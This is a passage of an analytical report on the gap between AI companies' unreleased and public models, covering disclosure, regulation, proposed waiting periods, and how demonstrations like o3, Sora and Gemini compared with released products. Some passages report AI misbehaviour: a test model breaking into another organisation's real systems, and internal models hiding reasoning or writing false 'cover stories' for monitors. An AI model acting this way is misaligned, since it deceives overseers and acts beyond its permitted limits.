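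The study is better evidence of why companies might hold back a model than of how likely they are to do it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Claude sorted their answers into categories. The abstract also gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of all 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. This is a weaker claim, because a company can reserve more of its models and still release some.

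In 2026, companies released models that can help with AI research, though half of those 20 researchers had expected otherwise. Anthropic, however, kept Mythos Preview and Model 2 from the public.

### Will the gap widen?

Patel expects the leading companies to stop releasing anything close to their best models as they move further into recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models.

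Patel first points out that when models improve faster, a delay of the same length creates a larger gap in ability between internal and public models. He also expects the delays to get longer. Preparing a model for customers takes people and computing power away from research, and that loss matters more as research speeds up. He also thinks that AI able to do some office jobs from start to finish is a year or two away, and that companies may then fear a public or government backlash every time they release a better model. Using the same model privately would attract less attention.

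Meanwhile, he argues, the benefits of release will shrink. A company that expects to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first has less reason to care about a few extra months of sales.

The point about pace is almost arithmetic, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed supports it. Anthropic's release pause also fits the idea that preparing models for the public is getting harder. But Amodei blamed the pause on the classifiers, and better classifiers would remove that obstacle.

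Revenue is a bigger problem for the argument. If Anthropic accounts for a third of all Claude use, other people account for two-thirds, and the company needs their money or investors' to pay for its research. OpenAI already had the incentives Patel describes, but it still chose to sell GPT-6 Astra, which the head of its Codex team called probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was private.

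Competition also favours release for now. As Buck pointed out, that could change if private models sped up one company's research enough for it to pull well ahead. It could then sell an older model that still beat everyone else's and keep the best for itself. Patel's prediction depends on such a lead, and a few months isn't yet enough.

Open-weight models limit how long the public would have to wait, but their developers learn partly from models that the leading companies have released. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept their best models private, these developers would have less to copy and their lag could grow beyond the present few months.

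The capability gap will probably widen if AI research keeps accelerating, even if companies continue to release new models on schedule. They are less likely to stop releasing strong models altogether while they still depend on customers and have rivals close behind. In the near term, they are more likely to sell the public restricted or somewhat weaker versions and keep the full models for staff and selected partners, as they already do with cybersecurity.

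## What can outsiders learn about unreleased models?

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from the companies that own them. The companies choose what to publish and usually publish it weeks or months after the event. California requires large developers to report on internal use every quarter, but those reports are confidential.

| Channel | How late the information comes | Who chooses it |
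|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually on the day of release; 42 days after first internal use for Mythos Preview | The company |
| Risk report | 30 days after the end of the period covered, for Anthropic's August 2026 report | The company |
| Reviews by outside evaluators | 97 and 113 days after the end of the same period | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions |
| Published research results | Unknown, because the company picks the date | The company |
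| Leaks and staff remarks | Often recent, but rarely dated | Employees and journalists |

### What the companies publish

A system card normally accompanies a release, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't get one. Mythos Preview was an exception. Risk reports are more useful because they also cover models the company has no plans to release. Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz says a 30-day delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The delay was about as long as Model 2's estimated lead over Mythos 5.

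The information also goes out of date between reports. The previous report came out in February, and if Anthropic again waits six months to publish the next one, its latest full account of its unreleased models will be seven months out of date by February 2027.

These reports can still be revealing. In the August one, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used Claude for eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic volunteered so much, some of it alarming. His approval is justified only if the company didn't leave out the worst, which readers can't check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) takes this as an admission that a report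 can be hundreds of pages long and still be incomplete.

Sometimes even the company doesn't know what its unreleased model has done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's real systems. The test's instructions told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found the overlooked transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and published its account on 9 September, seven months after Opus 4.6 became public.

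Research results show what an unreleased model can do at its best. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mills mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Companies decide when to announce such successes and don't have to mention the failures. They have less control over news of an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim can notice and disclose it.

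### Evaluators and leaks

Outside evaluators can tell readers how strong a company's evidence is. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its February judgment of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

How much evaluators can say depends on their agreement with the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes to the review after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept the conclusions.

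For a second review, published on 5 November, METR saw much more private data. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days before publication. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in 113 days.

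Leaks can reach the public before any official document does, but they are less precise. Mills's sources, for example, said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Anonymous sources choose what to tell, and they rarely give a model's name or a score that others could check. Employees who speak under their own names may wait until a model is released, as OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux did before calling Astra a competitive advantage.

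### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to someone else. The duty to publish a transparency report therefore applies only to external releases. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe several other duties that do apply to models used inside a large developer:

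- The company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- It must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".
- It must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every quarter.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and say whether internal use was involved.
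- It must give employees who deal with these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Of these, only the framework has to be public. New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state, which California does not.

The law in the European Union is less clear. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But for general-purpose models, the article on the Act's scope mentions only placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) closes most of this gap, because it treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They also think the exemption for scientific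 research should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. In May 2026, Pistillo still called the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question.

Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market affects how much European regulators see. Under the code of practice, a company must submit detailed model reports when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents. If regulators accepted the recital's broad meaning of "placed on the market", they could presumably demand more.

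One of the three gaps Kwon and Casper identify in these laws is that neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a company can argue that staff are still only trying a model out. Another arises because internal models change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be far more capable, but if the company had classed each change as minor, it would not have had to update its disclosures before the next quarterly summary.

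California's officials receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check them. Officials who can demand more detail must still know which model to ask about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

Quarterly reporting is also slow for this industry. Recent release gaps seem to have lasted three months at most, so officials could receive a summary after the model is public. Quarterly summaries are more useful for models that a company keeps internal for longer or never releases.

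### Which models count as internal?

Researchers disagree about what internal deployment means, and the definition determines which models a company would have to report. Kwon and Casper use a common definition, which covers systems available only within the developer's own organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" for its developer, even if customers can use it too. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems.

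The two definitions give different results for some models:

| Model | Available only inside the company | Performs privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, after partners got access | No | Yes |
| A public model that staff use to write training code | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model that only drafts contracts | Yes | No |

Some definitions are a little looser. Pistillo cites one that allows access for a few external experts, but Mythos Preview went to whole companies.

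Charnock and colleagues chose their definition because a model can affect its successors whether or not the public can use it, which is a good reason if the aim is to track risk. For measuring the capability gap, their definition is both too broad and too narrow, because it includes public models that anyone can test and excludes a powerful private model used for other work. A company could escape the exclusive definition by giving a single partner access. To reveal the gap, a rule would have to cover every model that staff use for any purpose and that is more capable than the company's best public one.

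What outsiders can learn also depends on what the law counts as a separate model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. If the law treats such a version and the public one as the same model, outsiders may wrongly assume that employees have access to nothing more than customers do.

### Regular reports and embedded evaluators

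Charnock and colleagues want companies to report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The reports would not be tied to releases, so they would cover models that never come out. One of the four questions the researchers consider most important is how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models. Even a broad answer would give outsiders a regular official account of the capability gap. The researchers also suggest publishing scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research, though these may soon be too easy for the best models.

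Companies could object that the reports would expose trade secrets. Competitors might learn about a new training run long before release, or see that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research and feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues reply that the public could get a summary, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and trusted evaluators got the details in confidence. This would probably protect most secrets, but regulators would learn much more than the public.

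A company could also understate what its models can do. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written statement can be held against them if contrary evidence emerges later. This deterrent is stronger for a model that is eventually released than for one that outsiders never get to test.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have much the same access as its employees, could check such statements. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

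Outsiders can learn new facts even from limited access. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The forgotten Opus 4.6 incident also surfaced because Anthropic was preparing records for an evaluator.

The main objection is that the public must still rely on an intermediary who can't disclose everything, as with METR's heavily redacted October assessment. METR's right to say when redactions matter partly answers this, since readers at least learn that an independent organisation has seen the evidence and what it concluded. A company can also withdraw access that it granted voluntarily. To address this, Amodei proposes putting embedded evaluators into law, as one of his five principles for federal legislation.

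### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Another of Amodei's principles is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. After training a new model, a company would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop a more capable one, and the wait could become much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

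The waiting period would make secrecy less valuable, because a company couldn't yet use the model for its own most important research and would lose less by preparing it for customers. It would not by itself require the company to tell the public anything. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Outsiders could learn about models much earlier, provided the law required companies to publish these assessments.

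Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, object that the wait would do too little to delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), because research would continue with the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a 60-day wait postpones ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

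The estimated delay is still about twice as long as the waiting period, presumably because the rule would apply to each new model. Amodei can also reply that the waiting period could grow. But a longer wait would not necessarily narrow the capability gap, because the rule would let a company keep the new model private and use it for other work.

Enforcement is harder. An employee might use the new model to fix a general programming tool that the research team also uses, and it is unclear whether that counts as helping to build a successor. Kwon and Casper argue that ordinary work and AI research are difficult to separate inside these companies. Embedded evaluators could inspect records of how staff use a model, but lawmakers would still need to specify which uses are forbidden.

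### Patel's amendment

Patel supports the waiting period but would add the condition that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been public for at least 90 days. Mills says people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating nearly the opposite idea, keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and could have it ready for customers on 1 March. These are the earliest dates on which the model could help build its successor:

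| Rule | Earliest date | Must the public have the model by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 15 January | No |
| Amodei's proposal, with a 60-day wait | 2 March | No |
| Patel's amendment | 30 May | Yes, for 90 days |

Outsiders would learn the most under Patel's version, because they could test the model themselves instead of relying on the company's description. That version would also limit the capability gap in AI research, because staff could not use a private model for that work.

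The strongest objection is the risk of misuse, since some of Mills's sources doubt that the newest models can be released safely at all. Patel would let companies take as long as they need to build safeguards. He also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted part of that argument, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But if the only danger comes from malicious users, Patel's rule would delay research even though employees don't pose that danger.

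His concessions on safety also reduce what outsiders would learn. He would allow the public version to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the wait. He also says releasing Fable would have been enough to let Anthropic use Mythos for its own research. Users could then test the model's general ability but not the research skill that makes it most valuable to its developer.

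A company could also technically comply by releasing a heavily restricted version or charging a price that almost nobody would pay. The law would have to define how similar the public version must be to the internal one and what counts as public. Because outsiders can see little evidence of an unreleased model, enforcing the amendment would probably also require embedded evaluators.

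## How closely does the released product match the demonstration?

The public also learns about unreleased models from demonstrations. The released product usually arrives months later, often with less computing power per answer or without some features. Of the fifteen previews in the table, only two, Google's Bard and OpenAI's o3-mini, led within 90 days to a product that closely matched the announcement.

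The dates are those of the companies' public announcements. Where a rollout took several days, the interval ends on its first day. The table covers only public demonstrations and results, so it omits the private showing of GPT-4 to Bill Gates.

| Preview | Shown | Public could use it | Interval | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, Google's conversational model | 18 May 2021 | 21 March 2023, in Bard, by waiting list | 672 days | Much smaller model |
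| Bard, Google's chatbot | 6 February 2023 | 21 March 2023, by waiting list | 43 days | None of note |
| GPT-4's image input | 14 March 2023 | 25 September 2023 | 195 days | Refused to identify people in photos |
| Google's Gemini video | 6 December 2023 | 11 December 2024, in a developer tool | 371 days | Live video needed a newer model |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 days | Faster model; clips of up to 20 seconds, not a minute |
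| GPT-4o's voice | 13 May 2024 | 24 September 2024 | 134 days | One voice withdrawn, singing blocked, live video later |
| GPT-4o's image generation | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 316 days | None of note |
| Apple's personalised Siri | 10 June 2024 | Not by 12 January 2026 | More than 19 months | Apple rebuilt the system |
| o3-mini | 20 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 42 days | None of note |
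| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days | Different model, less computing per answer |
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | Not released as such | None | Rivals released similar ability |
| Genie 3, Google's world generator | 5 August 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 177 days | Sessions of 60 seconds, not a few minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 days | Most cybersecurity requests go to an older model |
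| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Within days (inferred) | A few days | Refuses to write code that demonstrates an attack |
| Research version of Claude (Riemann hypothesis) | November 2026 | Not by 5 December 2026 | Too recent | Unknown |

Epoch AI puts the partners' first access to Mythos Preview in late March, but Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

### From LaMDA to Bard

LaMDA had the longest wait of any preview in the table whose end date is known. Google (2021) introduced it as "designed to converse on any topic" and hoped to build it into Assistant, Search and Workspace. At the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed conversations in which LaMDA played the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can have eerily human-like conversations* (2021).

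The first limited release came 15 months later and was much narrower. On 25 August 2022, Google began offering an app called AI Test Kitchen to small groups of people in the United States (SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022)). The app limited users to three guided exercises with LaMDA: exploring an imaginary place, breaking a goal into smaller tasks, or having a conversation in a "Dogs Edition" (Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*). When the app reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) told users that these were experimental demos and not finished products.

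On 21 March 2023 Google opened Bard to some users in the United States and the United Kingdom, as Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023) reported. Bard ran on a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA", according to Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback*. In a February announcement, excerpted in *Google announces ‘Bard’ powered by LaMDA*, Google said the smaller model needed much less computing power, so the company could serve more people and collect more feedback.

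Bard matched its own announcement but not the LaMDA demonstration. One of Google's promotional examples in February 2023 even showed Bard making a factual mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. By the time Google dropped the waiting list in May, it had moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2.

### Editing and chosen examples

Google's Gemini video of December 2023 is the best-known case of misleading editing. The video, about six minutes long, appears to show Gemini watching a person draw, play games and make hand gestures, and replying aloud immediately. But Google's staff had given the model still images and written prompts, and the video's makers added the voice afterwards. Google admitted in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers.

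Google also published many of the prompts on its developer blog. In the video, Gemini appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from a person's moving hand. On the blog, staff show it pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it is a game. The model could identify the game from those pictures, but the video made it look faster and less reliant on help than it was. Google released the model, Gemini Ultra, to paying customers two months after the video, but it could not hold a spoken conversation about live video. Google first offered that a year after the video, to anyone who signed up for its developer tool, and then to users of its phone app in 2025.

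A company can mislead without editing its demonstration if it shows only the best results. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time. If staff try it 20 times, they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one success to show, while a customer who tries once has a 10% chance of success.

Real attempts are less independent than that, because a model fails some problems no matter how many attempts it gets. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it on each one 100 more times, but it solved none.

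On the day OpenAI showed Sora, Sam Altman invited people online to suggest scenes and posted several of the results within hours, so OpenAI had not prepared all the examples in advance. But he chose which ones to post. The makers of *Air Head*, a short film that OpenAI used to promote Sora, heavily edited Sora's output. One of them, Patrick Cederberg, guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used.

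### Features that come late or disappear

In October 2024 OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said Sora was still not public because the company needed to improve the model, prevent impersonation and find enough computing power. The version released in December, Sora Turbo, was cheaper and much faster than the one shown in February, but its clips lasted at most 20 seconds. OpenAI also restricted uploads of pictures of people at first.

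GPT-4o's voice mode also lost features for safety and legal reasons. OpenAI had promised that subscribers would get it within weeks of the May 2024 demonstration. The company soon withdrew one of the voices, Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. In June it postponed the first tests by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content and partly to prepare for millions of users. The model had sung in the demonstration, but the released version had filters to prevent singing. OpenAI released live video, also part of the demonstration, in December.

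Genie 3 generates worlds from written descriptions that users can explore. In the August 2025 preview, a world stayed consistent for a few minutes, and users could type instructions to change it as they explored. The public version, Project Genie, limited each session to 60 seconds and at first didn't let users make those changes. Only Google's highest-paying subscribers in the United States could use it.

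The personalised Siri failed for a different reason. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said after Apple delayed the feature that the June 2024 demonstration had used real software, but that it had not worked reliably enough to release. In the demonstration, a user asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri combined details from an email with live flight information. Apple used the feature to advertise the iPhone 16. In March 2025, it announced that the work would take longer than expected and withdrew one of its advertisements.

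This explanation is plausible because such a request takes several steps. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, the whole request fails about one time in three. Apple could rehearse one request until it worked, but customers would make many different ones. Apple rebuilt the system, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would help run it. Apple still expected to release the feature that year.

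The 2026 previews differ from the released products mainly in cybersecurity, where safeguards keep customers of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra from using much of what the companies had demonstrated.

### Why o3 scored lower after its release

OpenAI's o3 is the best case for measuring the difference between the demonstrated and released models, because independent organisations tested the released model on the same benchmarks. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, only safety researchers could apply to use it, according to Willison's live notes. In February 2025, Altman said that o3 would become part of GPT-5 instead of being released separately. He changed his mind in April, and OpenAI released o3 to paying ChatGPT users and developers that month (OpenAI, 2025).

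| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle; 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at the low setting; 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath, very difficult maths | 25.2% | About 10% |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 96.7% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.7% | 83.3% |

The drop was about five points on the two exams and far larger on the tests that had made the preview famous.

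Computing power made a measurable difference on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that the preview cost $26 per puzzle with 6 attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, could pay a person about $5 to solve one. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, in both runs. The model therefore made about 170 times as many attempts in the expensive run but did not reason for longer on each one.

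ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3, at its high setting, answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. This figure is not comparable with the preview's scores, because the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be the ones it found easier. At the medium setting, o3 gave no answer to seven puzzles, which counted as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%.

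The difference between the preview's best score and the released model's 53% is 34.5 points. The test itself explains none of it, because ARC Prize used the same set of 100 non-public puzzles both times. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 explains 11.8 points, since the preview itself gained that much. The other 22.7 points are harder to divide up:

- The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had adjusted for chat and other products.
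- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. It told ARC Prize that it had not directly trained the released model on ARC-AGI. (ARC Prize's 2025 article says 75% of the whole dataset, but its original report is more specific.)
- Even the preview's cheaper run probably used more computing. The released model cost $2.52 per puzzle at medium on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, although the two estimates may use different prices per token.

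To separate these causes, ARC Prize would have needed to test a preview without the special training, using the same computing budget as the product. It had not tested such a version when it published the preview's scores.

The FrontierMath comparison is less clear because OpenAI ran the December test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the company's score as 25.2%, when most rival models had scored around 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI found the released model scored closer to 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the scores may differ because OpenAI used better scaffolding, more computing per problem, or a different set of problems. OpenAI tested on 180 problems, and Epoch AI tested on a later set of 290.

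The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 and the preview had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored about 16%. The preview would probably have solved some of the new problems, so the effect of the change is likely to be much smaller.

Extra computing could explain most of the gap. OpenAI's announcement included two scores for o3, one of at least 25% and one of 10% or less, and Epoch AI's result agrees with the lower one. Results for the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o3, are also consistent with this explanation. It solved 15% to 19% of the problems in Epoch AI's April tests and 33% at least once in 20 runs, a gain about as large as o3's drop. To turn such a gain into a higher score, OpenAI would have needed a good way to pick the right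 answer from many attempts.

Epoch AI's limit on the length of a model's work probably mattered less. In later tests, a limit ten times as high raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%, and some of that increase may have been chance. The remaining difference could come from the model itself, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested the preview on the later problems.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raises another doubt, because a developer that has seen a test's answers could train a model on them, which would inflate the model's score. OpenAI had funded the test and could see most of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it shortly before the o3 announcement.

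Epoch AI later looked for signs of this in a newer model. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on problems that Epoch AI had held back. On the three easier tiers, the model scored 52% on the problems OpenAI had and 42% on the held-back ones. On the hardest tier, it scored 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's later models but is not direct evidence about the o3 preview.

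Both o3 results also came from a faulty version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Models generally score higher on the corrected version, so o3's old scores should not be compared with those of Fable 5 and other recent models.

### When the public gets more than the preview

The released o3 was better than the preview in some ways. The preview accepted only text, while the product could also work with images. OpenAI had trained the product to search the web and run code as it worked. It typically answered in under a minute, whereas the preview had averaged nearly 14 minutes per puzzle in its expensive ARC-AGI run. Many customers would have preferred the product for everyday work. In June 2025 OpenAI added o3-pro, a version that spends longer on each problem, for developers and its highest-paying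 subscribers.

Later models overtook the preview. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 27% on FrontierMath at its high setting, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50%. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% in December 2025, at roughly one 390th of the preview's cost (The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*). That is about $12 per puzzle if the comparison is with the 1,024-attempt run. The public could use a model called o3 four months after the demonstration, but waited about a year for the ARC-AGI performance that OpenAI had demonstrated.

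Sometimes a competitor releases a similar product before the company that gave the demonstration. Google showed LaMDA 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it did not open Bard until 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Two smaller companies, Luma AI and Runway, had video generators open to everyone by July 2024, five months before OpenAI released Sora, though their early clips were shorter than those in OpenAI's preview.

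In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. The company did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. On 1 August it released a faster version of its system, which reached only bronze-medal level in the company's own tests, and gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that also solved five of the six problems. Anyone with enough computing power could then run a system with comparable results.

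### How typical are these previews?

Four of the fifteen previews (27%) led to a public product within 90 days. Nine (60%) took longer, counting Siri, which had still not arrived after 19 months. OpenAI did not release its Olympiad model as such, and it is too early to judge the research version of Claude. The median wait, excluding that version, is about six months. Three products closely matched their previews: Bard, o3-mini and GPT-4o's image generation. The image generation took ten months to arrive.

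The 90-day limit is arbitrary. o3 would count as prompt under a 120-day limit, and Fable 5 would count as late under a 60-day one. It would be better to measure lateness against the date a company promised, but companies often give no date or say only "in the coming weeks".

These percentages don't show how reliable previews are in general, because most of the cases were chosen for being famous, and several became famous because the product was late or the demonstration was misleading. People still discuss the Gemini video, but few people remember that o3-mini came out on schedule. The list deliberately includes some prompt deliveries to make it fairer, but the sample is still not random.

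The list also leaves out models that companies announced and released on the same day. For example, people could start using GPT-4o's ability to read text and images on the day of the demonstration that introduced its voice. Such launches have no delay to record, so counting them as previews would make the median wait much shorter.

Like the data on release gaps, these intervals leave out models that a company abandoned before showing them to anyone, and they don't yet include recent previews that will take a year to become products. The short intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are therefore weak evidence that companies are now quicker to deliver what they demonstrate.

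## How do previews and delayed releases affect what people believe about AI progress?

At any given time, people judge AI by different models. Employees and invited testers may already be using the next model. People who follow announcements have seen its demonstrations and test scores but usually can't try it. Most people know the version they use, which is often an old or free one.

All three groups can be wrong about the current state of AI. Insiders often use a model for the programming and research it does best, and may expect others to be as impressed as they are. Followers can mistake a selected example for typical performance or, after a few disappointments, dismiss a real advance. The larger public can assume that the technology still has the limits of an old model.

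| When | Insiders | People who followed announcements | Larger public |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT, or news about it |
| February 2024 | Sora | Sora clips that OpenAI chose to publish | News about Sora |
| Early August 2025 | GPT-5 | o3-pro, and publicity for GPT-5 | Mostly GPT-4o |
| Late April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's test results for Mythos Preview | Mostly free chatbots |

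### ChatGPT arrived after GPT-4

GPT-4 had finished training three to four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, but it still drew more attention to AI. It became the world's fastest-growing app, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a comparison of newspaper headlines before and after the launch, which found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative, especially in regional papers.

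Enthusiasts and sceptics were therefore arguing about a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. Someone who tested ChatGPT that December might have concluded that language models would make very poor lawyers. That was a reasonable judgement of ChatGPT, but the evidence was out of date for language models in general, as GPT-4's much better bar exam result showed 15 weeks later.

Specialists could make the same mistake. Sébastien Bubeck and Bill Gates both doubted language models until they saw GPT-4 in private, though their doubts were reasonable given the models available to them before then.

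Earlier access would not have settled every disagreement, because people who had seen the same product still drew different conclusions from it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test for many in the field", after the psychological test in which people interpret inkblots. Some researchers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, to arrive in a sudden leap, and they saw the release as bad for safety. Those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn from a weaker system first.

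### Tyler Perry's studio

A preview can affect a large investment before anyone outside the company can check what it shows. On 22 February 2024, a week after OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, the filmmaker Tyler Perry said he had stopped a project to enlarge his studio complex in Atlanta. The plan had been to spend $800 million and build 12 more soundstages. Mollman (2024) quotes him as saying the project was "currently and indefinitely on hold". Perry had already heard what such tools could do, but seeing the results was "mind-blowing", according to TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio*. He also expected many people in the industry to lose their jobs.

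Sora could not replace a film set in February 2024, so Perry was wrong if he thought it could. Filmmakers had to edit its clips heavily, and the public version made only short ones.

Perry's decision to pause building soundstages was reasonable if he treated the clips as evidence of where the technology was heading, and less so if he thought they showed a working tool. A soundstage lasts for decades, so its owner has to care more about what video generators will do in ten years than about what they do now. Pausing was also cheaper than building and regretting it, and Perry could restart later.

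The only evidence for his motive is his own account, and large building projects stop for many reasons. One famous case also doesn't show how often previews change investment decisions, and other studio owners presumably saw the same clips and carried on with their plans.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

GPT-5 had the opposite reception. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 after weeks of publicity, and Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) describes the response on social media as muted. Many users were confused, or angry that OpenAI had removed older models they had grown attached to.

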